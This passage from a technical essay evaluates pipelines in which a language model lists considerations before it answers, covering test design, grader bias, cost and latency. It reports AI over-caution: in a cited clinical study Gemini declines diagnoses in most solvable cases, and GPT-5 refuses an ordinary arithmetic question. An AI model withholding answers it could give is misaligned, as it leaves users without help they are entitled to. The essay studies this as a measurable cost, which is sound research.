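The format can also change the decision. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models on how urgently a patient needs care. On the four cases behind a widely reported failure rate, the original format led the models to recommend care that was too slow in 17% of answers. When the case used natural wording, the rate was 21% if the model had to choose a letter and 50% if it could answer freely. Every free-text failure was advice to seek care the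 same day, and most were plans that depended on the patient's next message, so a single category couldn't represent them properly.

Pochampally also found that a question's format can have a large effect. Across five equivalent ways of asking the same question, how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8 varied by only 4.2. A drawback of open answers is that some don't fit any of the possible decisions, as with 130 of the 1,440 that Pochampally collected.

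Tests with open answers still need paired cases. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, prompts like those above raised the share of answers that mentioned the constraint from 0.3–0.5 to 0.84–0.96. According to Li, Krishnan and Padman, the models mentioned it whether or not it applied. Their program counted a mention if the answer shared two content words with a description of the constraint, so it may have counted some answers that only repeated the question.

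For open answers, a tester should calculate S separately for the information in the answer and for its recommendations. Mentioning a consideration isn't over-activation by itself. For example, "Your fridge will stay upright, so you can switch it on straight away" mentions the fridge's position but correctly doesn't recommend waiting.

### The comparison to run

A pipeline adds text, reasoning and a particular set of instructions all at once. To find out which of these helps, a tester can run five versions on the same paired cases:

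| Version | What happens before the answer | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nothing, with built-in reasoning off | The starting point |
| Filler | Irrelevant text as long as the pipeline's list | Extra computation |
| General request to think | The model reasons as it likes | Writing any reasoning |
| Built-in reasoning | The model reasons as its developers trained it to | What users can get without a pipeline |
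| Pipeline | The model lists and selects considerations | The method itself |

The filler version matters because meaningless text helped Gemini answer factual questions, and it can help even more on other tasks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. On questions that required adding two recalled numbers, 50 dots raised its accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, so the tester should put it between the question and the answer.

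A general request to think could read:

> Someone asks: [question]
>
> Think carefully about this before you answer. Then give your recommendation in under 120 words.

Asking GPT-5.4 to think step by step raised its strict score on the 500-prompt test by 4.4 points, about half the 9-point gain from listing preconditions. If listing had been compared only with direct answers, all 9 points would have seemed to come from the list.

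The pipeline should beat both the general request and built-in reasoning. If it beats only the direct answer, the user might get the same benefit by switching reasoning on. The tester should use the same model version, word limit and style instructions throughout. Without a word limit, the pipeline could raise coverage just by writing longer answers, which have more room for caveats.

If the pipeline uses a second call, the general request needs one too. Otherwise, a gain might come from answering in a new call and not from the list. The tester can have the model write free notes in the first call, then include those notes in the prompt for the second.

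The pairs need checking. When Pochampally reviewed 24 pairs that were meant to change only the stakes or whether an action could be undone, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Removing the faulty pairs reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes from 41.7 to 12.0 percentage points and raised Claude Opus 4.8's to 100. Similar mistakes could easily reverse a conclusion about a pipeline. The tester should have people judge each version without seeing the other, as Li and colleagues did, and discard pairs on which they disagree.

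The final test also needs different questions from those used to tune the prompts. Rewriting an elicit prompt until it brings up the fridge's compressor shows little about how the prompt will handle other appliances.

### How many pairs are enough

A tester calculates the change in S for each pair and averages the changes. The tester can then use a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain that average is. A program draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and averages their changes. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval.

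Li and colleagues found a change of +0.027 for Claude Opus 4.6 with precondition listing (interval −0.040 to +0.097), so the prompt could have made the model as much as 4 points worse or nearly 10 points better. Their test was large enough to detect DeepSeek R1's drop of 0.311, but it could easily miss a real gain of 2 or 3 points.

The width of the interval gives a rough idea of how many pairs a larger test would need. For *n* pairs, the margin of error is about

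1.96 · σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the change from pair to pair. The margin for Claude was about 0.07 with 100 pairs, so σ was about 0.35. A margin of 0.03 would take about 520 pairs, and a margin of 0.02 about 1,200. Halving the margin always takes four times as many pairs.

Repeating the same questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Li and colleagues' test had 400 prompts, including two versions of each scenario with an added sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95.0% of the prompts correctly at least five times out of seven, and the same 95.0% correctly all seven times, so more repetitions would have shown almost nothing new. Repetition is more useful for a model whose answers vary.

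If a tester has only 100 pairs, it makes sense to choose one main comparison in advance, such as the pipeline against a general request to think. Testing every prompt on every model requires a stricter correction for multiple tests, which makes small gains even harder to detect.

### Keeping the grader neutral

Open-ended answers need a grader, which is usually another language model. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the grader knows the hidden constraint. They had GPT-5.4 grade answers from CORE-100 that a program had already scored, including 120 answers to questions without the constraint. The grader's notes still described the constraint as if it applied.

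Of those 120 answers, 96 were right, but the grader marked 95 of the 96 wrong. Its marks put the models' accuracy below 1%, when it was 80%. With neutral instructions that left out the constraint, the same grader agreed with the program on all 120 answers, and on all 360 answers to the other versions.

A similar fault might explain a large disagreement between two studies. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested the same four prompts on ten models and found that each raised over-activation by 0.42 to 0.48 on average. On CORE-100, the three main prompts changed pR by between −0.027 and +0.049. For GPT-5.4 with precondition listing, over-activation rose by 0.447 in the first study, while pR rose by 0.049 on CORE-100.

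Li, Krishnan and Padman used a single judge, Qwen3-32B, and list this as a limitation. The judge could have produced their result by marking every answer that mentioned the constraint as wrong, but nobody has shown that this happened. The scenarios also differed in wording, and one table gives a negative accuracy for cases without the constraint, which is impossible. Their estimate of the harm is therefore much less reliable than the one from CORE-100.

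A grader may be accurate overall but less reliable on cases without the constraint, which are the ones that measure over-activation. On answers from the 500-prompt collection, two people agreed with the judge 89.7% of the time on average, but on cases without the constraint, one agreed 86.8% of the time and the other only 74.7%. A human check should therefore include plenty of these cases.

Reference answers can mislead graders too. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), all five models gave zero to some fully correct answers because they differed from a false solution that the researchers had supplied. Incomplete references are a more ordinary problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that compared 624 answers with a reference wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the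 reference left out acceptable answers. Such one-sided errors are worse than scattered ones because they can consistently favour one version of a prompt. For example, a grader may penalise a pipeline for adding a good point that an expert forgot to include in the reference list.

A safer method is to have the grader report what the answer recommends and let a program decide whether that is right. For the fridge pair, the grader's prompt could read:

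> Here is a question: [question]
>
> Here is an answer: [answer]
>
> Which option does the answer recommend: the car, the van or neither? Does it tell the person to let the fridge stand before switching it on: yes, no or only under some condition? Quote the sentence that supports each reply. Do not judge whether the advice is correct.

The grader gets this prompt for both versions of the question. A separate key, which the grader never sees, records that the right reply to the second question is "yes" when the fridge lies on its side and "no" when it stands up. The tester should also hide which version of the pipeline produced each answer and remove any visible list of considerations, since the list would reveal the version.

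Regrading the answers with a model from another company is a useful check on the first grader. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed all but 6 of the 1,491 answers that Grok 4.3 had marked correct, and the main effect was the same size with either grader. Agreement is less reassuring when both graders receive the same notes, because a mistake in the notes can mislead them both.

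## What the extra step costs

Listing considerations first usually takes a second call to the model. The user pays for more tokens and waits longer, and some answers get worse because they become too noncommittal.

### The price of a second call

Companies that sell access to models charge one price for input tokens (the prompt) and a higher one for output tokens (what the model writes). For a call with *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens,

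cost = (I · a + O · b) / 1,000,000,

where *a* and *b* are the prices per million input and output tokens. If the answer keeps its length, a separate call for the list adds

extra cost = (E · a + L · b + (L + J) · a) / 1,000,000.

Here *E* is the length of the elicit prompt, *L* the length of the list, and *J* the length of the instructions that accompany the list in the final prompt. The user pays for the list twice, first as output and then as input.

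Suppose the question and relevant facts take 200 tokens, the instruction added to each of the two calls takes 50, the list takes 150 and the answer takes 200. A direct answer then uses 200 input tokens and 200 output tokens, while the two calls together use 650 input tokens and 350 output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about 0.75 words, so the list is about 110 words long and the answer about 150.

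The table shows what this example costs at prices that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek published between September and November 2026. The DeepSeek figures use the peak-hour prices in its *Models & Pricing*, and the company charges half as much the rest of the time.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 direct answers | 1,000 two-call answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
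| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.12 | $0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.32 | $3.96 | $1.06 | $2.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $4.80 | $9.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $9.60 | $19.20 |

The second call roughly doubles the bill, but adds only about a cent per answer even with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures leave out built-in reasoning, which can easily cost more than the list. OpenAI notes that higher reasoning effort can change how many tokens a request uses, but not the price per token.

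Putting the list and the answer in one call, as in Jo's short prompt, would add $3.20 instead of $4.80 per 1,000 answers with Claude Opus 5.5. A select call that halved the list would add about another $3 per 1,000 answers, and checking the answer against three points in separate calls would add about another $4.

If both calls include the same 5,000-token document, the second copy adds $20 per 1,000 answers with Claude Opus 5.5, four times the cost of the list itself. Prompt caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed, reduces that extra cost to $6. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and, for this model, 0.05 times the input price to reuse it.

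The cached text has to come first and be identical in both prompts, so a user's preference for short answers should come after it. The first call can then leave the preference out.

### The delay

The extra wait is about

w + L / v,

where *w* is the time before the model starts writing the list and *v* is the number of tokens it writes per second. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives a speed of 78.1 tokens per second for that model, so a list of 150 tokens takes 1.9 seconds. If each call also takes a second to start, the complete answer arrives after 6.5 seconds instead of 3.6.

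The wait may feel longer than that, because most chat programs display an answer while the model is still writing it. In this example, the user would see the first word after 3.9 seconds instead of 1. Built-in reasoning can add far more to the wait than the list does. A thousand tokens of reasoning before the list would add another 13 seconds, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reasons by default.

The model can generate several lists at the same time, so sampling five takes little longer than sampling one, although merging them takes another call. The select and answer steps can't start until the steps before them finish.

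Delay hardly matters for a report that runs overnight, and accepting it can save money. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply. For some models, including GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window.

### The price of a repaired answer

Most extra calls change nothing important, because the direct answer would have been complete anyway or because the pipeline misses the point too. If the share of answers that lack a critical point falls from m₀ to m₁, then

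extra calls per repaired answer = 1 / (m₀ − m₁).

Multiplying this by the cost of one extra call gives the price per repaired answer.

In the two-stage experiment in *Remembered as Brief*, the missing rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 0.47 to 0.19, so each repaired answer took 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6, extra calls. For GPT-6 Luna, the rate fell from 0.26 to 0.17, so each repaired answer took about 11 extra calls. With the token counts above, each repaired answer costs about 0.42 cents for DeepSeek and 0.13 cents for Luna, which needs three times as many calls but has much cheaper tokens.

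The cheaper alternative is the one-line instruction never to leave out information that could affect the user's decision. It adds only about 50 input tokens and no extra call. For DeepSeek, it lowered the missing rate by 0.16, at about 0.04 cents per repaired answer. The benefit of paying for a second call is therefore only the repairs that the instruction doesn't already achieve.

| Model | Extra calls per repair, compared with no fix | Extra calls per repair, compared with the instruction |
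|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.8 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.7 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11 | 11 |

The figure of 33 for Claude Haiku means little because its two results were too close to tell apart. Even the figure of 11 for Luna is imprecise. The study reports a p-value of at most 0.02 for the improvement over no fix, and if the value was exactly 0.02, a rough 95% confidence interval is 6 to 70 extra calls.

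The number of extra calls needed to repair one omission also depends on how often the direct answer leaves out a critical point. When DeepSeek wasn't pressed to be brief, as it was in the experiment, it left one out in only 7% of answers. If answering in two stages repaired the same proportion of those omissions, about 60%, each repair would take 24 extra calls instead of 3.6.

Allowing a longer answer may be another cheap remedy. When the models had a note about the user's anxiety or preference for brevity, they left out a critical point 14 percentage points more often than without one. Among answers of the same length, the difference was only 3 points. Much of the increase in omissions was therefore associated with shorter answers, so a higher word limit is worth trying before adding a call. An extra 150 tokens in DeepSeek's answer would cost about half as much as the separate list. The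 user would have to read a longer answer, though, and may have good reasons for wanting a short one.

### When caution costs correct answers

Listing missing information can also stop a model from answering a question it could have answered. The best measurement of this effect comes from medicine. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four models clinical questions, many of them with important details removed. Each model answered 300 questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that required four headed sections: the evidence present, the evidence missing, whether the evidence was sufficient, and the answer. The second prompt also told the model not to give a definite diagnosis or treatment if the information was insufficient.

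| Outcome | Standard prompt | Evidence-sufficiency prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined to give a definite answer | 32.8% | 66.9% |
| Asked for missing information | 10.6% | 63.8% |
| Named the evidence that was removed | 8.3% | 19.4% |
| Recommended a potentially harmful treatment | 13.2% | 3.3% |
| Median length | 143 words | 186 words |

The models asked for information much more often, but seldom named the detail that had been removed from the question. The values in the third row are lower partly because some questions had nothing removed, but many of the requests were probably for something other than the missing detail.

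An extra 43 words cost about a tenth of a cent at $20 per million output tokens, and a doctor reading 240 words a minute needs about 11 seconds to read them. Two rewordings of the prompt produced much longer answers, with medians of 289 and 348 words, but Afrasyab tried these rewordings on only two of the models and on fewer questions.

The main measure was unsafe overconfidence, meaning that a model gave a definite diagnosis or plan on insufficient evidence without clearly expressing uncertainty or asking for the missing information. The overall rate fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. Afrasyab also gave the models cases with enough information for a diagnosis, to test whether the extra step made them less accurate. The last column shows the change in the share of these cases they diagnosed correctly.

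| Model | Unsafe overconfidence | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% → 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% → 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% → 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% → 50.7% | −58 points |

In a severe case of over-activation, Gemini declined to give a diagnosis in 82% of the cases it had enough information to solve, so its accuracy fell from 75% to 17%. The study also reports an overall loss of 30 points, from 80.3% to 50.3%, but the plain average of the four models' losses is 19 points. Gemini must have accounted for more than an equal share of the cases, so the figures for each model are more useful.

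Two further prompts show how much of the effect came from listing. Both kept the four headings, but one gave no instruction to hold back and the other told the model to commit to an answer. On a subset of 120 questions per model, unsafe overconfidence was 46.7% with the standard prompt, 37.7% with the headings alone, 22.9% with the full prompt, and 79.8% with the headings and the instruction to commit.

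Writing the headed parts therefore accounted for 9 of the 24 points, and the instruction to hold back accounted for the other 15. The headings alone also produced few requests for information (14.6% of answers). Afrasyab doesn't report how many correct diagnoses would have been lost with the headings alone, the figure that matters most for a plain list. Much of Gemini's loss may have come from the instruction to hold back.

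### How the judge changes the result

The measured benefit depends heavily on the grader. The safety figures above are based on GPT-5.4-nano's grades. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers with the same criteria, unsafe overconfidence fell by 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Among the answers that both models graded, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times.

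Two physicians reviewed a set containing many of these disputed answers, without knowing the prompt or either grade, and sided with Sonnet on all 46 they could judge. In another sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. The improvement is probably real, since both graders found it, but its size is uncertain. The same applies to the fall in harmful recommendations, which GPT-5.4-nano also graded.

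The measured 58-point drop in correct diagnoses depends on grades from a third grading model, GPT-5.4-mini, and no physician checked those grades. The drop is too large to dismiss as noise, but a consistent grading error could have exaggerated it.

### When more facts make a case look settled

Gemini held back too often, but a longer list could also make a model too ready to decide. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat the number of known facts as a sign that they know enough. The researchers call this tendency factor coverage bias.

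They used medical scores, which give a clear answer to whether the known facts are enough. CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals still possible and θ is the threshold, the case is decidable when

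S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ.

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the case is decidable even if the other three facts are unknown. If a patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure, and their age, diabetes status and stroke history are unknown, the total could be anything from 1 to 5. Ruling out diabetes narrows the range to between 1 and 4, but the case is still undecidable.

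The researchers showed five models pairs of cases and asked which case in each pair had enough information to decide. They then added a relevant fact to one case or the other that didn't change the right answer. The table shows the error rates with reasoning at the highest setting tested.

| Model | No added fact | Fact added to the decidable case | Fact added to the undecidable case |
|---|---|---|---|
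| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.0% | 10.8% | 29.2% |

Every model made more mistakes when the extra fact belonged to the undecidable case, although for GPT-5.5 the difference could be due to chance. Length can't explain the pattern, because with reasoning off, irrelevant text of the same length made the models less likely to choose the case that contained it. Reasoning removed most of that effect.

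The same bias may affect lists that models write themselves, but this is an inference. Watanabe and colleagues added new facts about a patient to the prompt, whereas a list of considerations mostly restates what the model already knows and may include open questions. They also tested only forced choices between two cases, a format they chose partly because it makes biases easier to see. They did not test single cases or information that accumulates during a conversation.

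Still, the risk is plausible. Six sensible points about the fridge could make the model more confident in recommending the car, even if nobody has said whether the other furniture needs a van. The definition of a decidable case suggests a remedy, which is to ask whether each unknown could change the advice:

> You don't know the following: [unknowns]
>
> For each one, would any realistic answer change your recommendation? If so, ask about it or give advice for each case. If not, don't ask about it.

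The furniture passes this test, unlike the roof rails. The same prompt might also have reduced Gemini's needless refusals, but neither study tried it. Watanabe and colleagues do cite their own earlier research, in which worked examples of the procedure improved such judgments.

### When to run the step

The step is worth running if

(m₀ − m₁) · H > c + D + r · W.

On the left, *H* is the average harm from an answer that leaves out a critical point. On the right, *c* is the price of the extra tokens, *D* is the harm from the delay, *r* is the share of answers that the step makes worse, and *W* is the average harm from each of those answers.

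The token price is rarely the deciding factor. If an omission costs the user $1 on average, DeepSeek's improvement of 0.28 makes the step worth 28 cents per answer, more than 200 times its token price. A much bigger concern is that the step makes some answers worse. In the clinical study, GPT-5.5 gave 19 fewer overconfident answers per 100 questions but lost 2 correct diagnoses per 100 solvable cases. Gemini gave 30 fewer overconfident answers but lost 58 correct diagnoses. If both kinds of case were equally common, the prompt would be worth using with Gemini only if an overconfident answer did about twice as much harm as a lost diagnosis.

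A pipeline should therefore run when an omission would be expensive or dangerous, a test on similar questions has found a real recall gap, and the user can wait a few more seconds. The question of where to put a generator meets the first and last conditions, but a test is needed to determine whether it meets the second. If the one-line instruction or a higher word limit closes most of the gap, the second call can improve the answer only slightly.

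A product that handles many kinds of question doesn't need the same procedure for all. If one question in ten involves health, safety, legal rights or a large sum of money, running the pipeline only on those cuts the average extra cost per question by 90%, not counting the cost of sorting. The sorting needs its own test, because a dangerous question can look routine, as the one about the generator does.

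## Whether the gains survive in reasoning models

A listing prompt can help a model by making it write before it answers, by helping it recall related facts, or by settling which points the answer must contain. Reasoning models already write at length before answering, so a prompt that only made them do that should add nothing. A prompt that helps the model recall facts or decide what to include could still be useful.

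### Prompts that make the model reason

The most careful comparison is *ReasonLab*, which tested direct prompting and seven other techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, in fields from medicine to industrial sensors. Eight models answered without built-in reasoning and four with it. Within each group, every model answered the same questions with every technique, and the same program extracted all the answers.

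The table shows how much each technique changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with asking directly.

| Technique | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Write and solve similar problems first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-solve | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Step by step, as an expert | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Step by step, with inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
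| Repeat the question | −1.15 | −0.39 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |

Without built-in reasoning, all five prompts that asked the model to reason helped, and the differences between them were not significant. A short instruction to think step by step worked about as well as having the model write three solved examples. With built-in reasoning, the benefit disappeared, and the only significant change was that having the model write a background document made its answers worse.

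The four reasoning models averaged 70.8% with direct prompting, so they had room to improve. The p-value for plan-and-solve implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of about 0.4. This rough calculation treats the 40 combinations of model and question set as independent.

The two groups contained different models, so the table doesn't show how turning on reasoning affects a given model. ReasonLab tested this separately, with direct prompts only. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points, from 61.2% to 73.9%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.10 points. GPT-5.4's gain is much larger than the gain from any prompt in the table, although none of those prompts were tested on GPT-5.4.

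Allowing more reasoning helped much less than turning reasoning on. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.48 to 2.10 points, depending on the model. The models used only 7% to 20% of the higher limit on average.

The study didn't test step-back prompting, self-ask or precondition listing, and its four reasoning models were all open-weight models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. Its multiple-choice scores also don't drop when an explanation leaves out a risk. The results are good evidence against using a prompt merely to start the model reasoning, but they provide little evidence about whether listing considerations first makes an answer more complete.

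The study also shows how a scoring mistake can make a scaffold look worse than it is. When the models wrote similar problems first, they answered each one in the same format as the final answer. A program that read the first answer instead of the last would have lowered this technique's measured accuracy from 53.0% to 22.5%. A pipeline that writes intermediate answers therefore needs to mark the final one clearly.

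### Older scaffolds on harder problems

Some scaffolds can make a reasoning model worse. *Asking the Right Questions* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 difficult competition maths problems. It ran each method 20 times per problem, using GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 69.8% |
| Analogical prompting | 58.6% |
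| Plan-and-solve | 60.7% |
| Least-to-most | 64.2% |
| Majority vote over three attempts | 70.0% |
| Solve an easier related problem first, in separate calls | 72.8% |
| Revise the solution repeatedly | 73.2% |

The three older scaffolds lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 11.2 points. But two of them, analogical prompting and plan-and-solve, had almost no average effect on the reasoning models in ReasonLab, which included GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. The drop may therefore depend on the difficulty of the problem or the wording of the prompt. Hu and colleagues didn't test the cause.

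Their own method, ARQ, splits the work into three calls. The model first writes an easier related problem, such as a special case of the original. It then solves that problem, and finally attempts the original with the solved problem in its prompt. The model can reason in every call, but a program passes only the results to the next one, which worked better than including the reasoning.

ARQ scored 3 points higher than asking the question directly, while a majority vote over three attempts scored only 0.2 points higher. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the gain. But 3 points on 100 problems is a small difference, and repeated revision scored slightly higher than ARQ.

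The related problems varied greatly in quality. Hu and colleagues generated 20 related problems for each original in three sets of maths problems and identified the one that helped most. The best ones improved performance by 13% on average when the model that wrote them had reasoned at length, and by 5% when it had reasoned briefly. Choosing the best of 20 unrelated problems gave no improvement. Some of the related problems lowered accuracy, perhaps because they were misleading or the model solved them wrongly.

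The 13% can't be achieved in practice, because finding the best problem required knowing the right answer to the original one. A pipeline for advice has the same difficulty in its select step.

### Rules that restrict the answer

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) offers weaker evidence. It compared a plain step-by-step prompt with a stricter one on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The stricter prompt told the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and no outside common sense.

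With GPT-4o, the strict prompt scored 97% and the plain one 93% on 100 problems. With GPT-5, the strict prompt scored lower, 94.0% against 96.4% on 1,317 problems. In one example, a girl sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 treated this as ambiguous between the same price per cup and the same total, and refused to answer.

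The study has several weaknesses. Khan ran each prompt once per problem, on a single set of problems. Khan names a version of GPT-5 dated October 2024, but the one in ReasonLab dates from August 2025. At least one of the errors Khan reports is also doubtful. In a sequence that begins 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, the differences suggest that the next number is 17. Khan marks 17 wrong because the rule stated in the problem gives 18, but that rule doesn't fit the earlier numbers.

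The strict prompt told the model not to use its knowledge and didn't ask for a list, so its failure with GPT-5 isn't evidence against listing. But it does suggest that telling a capable model to answer using *only the listed points* could stop it from adding something obvious that the list missed. The final prompt should require the model to use the listed points but allow it to add others.

### Prompts that bring facts to mind

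Developers mostly train reasoning models on problems with checkable solutions, such as maths and programming. Reasoning that works well for a proof may not be the best way to recall a fact. To test this, Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that were already reasoning (*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

The researchers tested the models, without access to documents, on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the second of which comes from real Google searches. For comparison, they also used MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows accuracy without and with the added instruction.

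| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% → 61.2% | 30.7% → 32.0% | 80.9% → 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1% → 56.1% | 28.0% → 28.7% | 85.8% → 84.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7% → 12.8% | 7.4% → 7.6% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% → 91.5% | 57.0% → 58.1% | 90.4% → 91.6% |

All eight results on factual questions improved, by 0.8 points on average, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the instruction helps with recall but not with maths. This is true of the three smaller models, but GPT-5.2 also improved significantly on MATH, by more than it did on either set of factual questions. The instruction may simply have encouraged the strongest model to work more carefully.

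The gain is small compared with the gain from reasoning itself. When the three downloadable models answered without reasoning, their accuracy on factual questions fell by 6.9 points on average. Built-in reasoning therefore already provides most of the benefit that a general prompt could bring.

Training improved accuracy much more. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, rewarding correct answers without prescribing how the model should reason. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Training the model to imitate its own successful reasoning raised it only to 63.8%.

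The benefit carried over to other questions but was smaller. Accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA and from 71.5% to 74.5% on StrategyQA. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% could be due to chance.

It is unclear whether the trained model searches its memory better. Its reasoning on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and in many of the answers that training corrected, the right name came up earlier. For example, when asked about Canada's first woman prime minister, the original model reasoned that Canada had never had one, while the trained model named Kim Campbell at once. Ma and Hewitt found it hard to separate better reasoning from better judgment about which guess to trust.

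Even after training, adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 70.0% to 70.6%. But the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 63.6% to 62.1%. So although the instruction slightly improves recall, it could give worse results in a program that needs a bare name or number.

None of these experiments asked the model to list related facts. The closest test with reasoning models is in ReasonLab, where the model wrote a background document from memory and then used it to answer. This lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model relied on its own errors. A list of considerations carries the same risk, although it is shorter and easier to check.

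Even with reasoning on, the strongest models in the tests by Calderon and colleagues couldn't recall every fact they had stored, so there is still room to improve recall. A specific cue, such as asking what happens to a fridge's compressor when the fridge lies on its side, might recover some of the facts they missed. A general request to think harder will probably recover few.

### Omissions that reasoning leaves in place

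Reasoning gives a model more chances to think of a point, but the model may still not mention it to the user. In the two-stage experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned before answering but still left out critical points, often deliberately. It isn't clear that longer reasoning would have helped.

Recent models also left out points in their open answers in Okumura's study and the cancer study. These studies are weaker evidence about reasoning, because we can't tell from a model's name whether it reasoned. In ReasonLab, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced no reasoning tokens when the researchers requested none, but GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off. A tester should therefore record both the setting and the number of reasoning tokens for each answer.

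Listing does less well in forced-choice tests. In the paired test of hidden constraints, listing preconditions didn't help DeepSeek R1, which always reasons. Prompts can help a reasoning model more when the question is open-ended and the missing point doesn't decide between two options.

When an answer omits a point, a tester can check whether the model's visible reasoning includes it, just as they would check a list. If the reasoning includes the point, the final prompt needs to be stricter. Otherwise, a prompt that asks for preconditions or risks is worth trying. This check is less reliable when a provider shows only a summary of the reasoning.

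A prompt for a reasoning model can also specify the contents of the answer and leave the method to the model:

> Someone asks: "I'm moving house on Saturday. My fridge fits in my estate car if I lay it on its side. Should I do that, or pay £70 for a van?"
>
> Your answer must cover:
> - what the person should do
> - anything they have to do before or afterwards for this to work
> - any unknown fact that would change your advice
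>
> Leave out a part if nothing belongs in it.

The second part of the prompt could lead the model to mention that the fridge must stand upright afterwards, even though the prompt doesn't name the compressor. The prompt needs testing on other questions, because a similar request in the cancer study made most models' answers less faithful to the patient's record.

### Training a model to write useful notes

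Developers can also train models to produce the list. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write short notes ("abstractions") about a maths problem and another to solve the problem using the notes. A note might suggest a technique, state a useful intermediate result or warn against a common mistake.

For example, one problem is about sets of divisors of 2025 whose least common multiple is 2025. The note suggests describing each divisor by its powers of 3 and 5. Since 2025 = 3⁴ · 5², the set must include a divisor with 3⁴ and one with 5², possibly the same one. This turns a question about common multiples into a simpler counting problem.

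Training works as follows:

1. The first model reads a problem and writes notes.
2. The second model tries to solve the problem several times using those notes.
3. The first model's reward is the share of these attempts that succeed.
4. The second model earns a reward for a correct answer only when its prompt contains notes.

For a problem *x* and notes *z*, the first model's reward is

r(x, z) = average accuracy of the answers that the second model samples from p(y | x, z).

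The reward depends on whether the notes help, so nobody has to judge whether they look sensible. The first model could solve the problem and put the answer in its notes, so Qu and colleagues told it not to reveal the solution and used another model to check. The rule in step 4 keeps the second model from learning to solve problems while ignoring the notes.

The table compares Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, before and after training. "Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on the same problems without notes. Each cell gives average accuracy without notes, then with them.

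| Version | AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR Hard | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.8% → 36.3% | 20.2% → 22.1% | 86.4% → 78.0% |
| Ordinary training | 37.9% → 34.9% | 21.7% → 21.9% | 86.4% → 82.0% |
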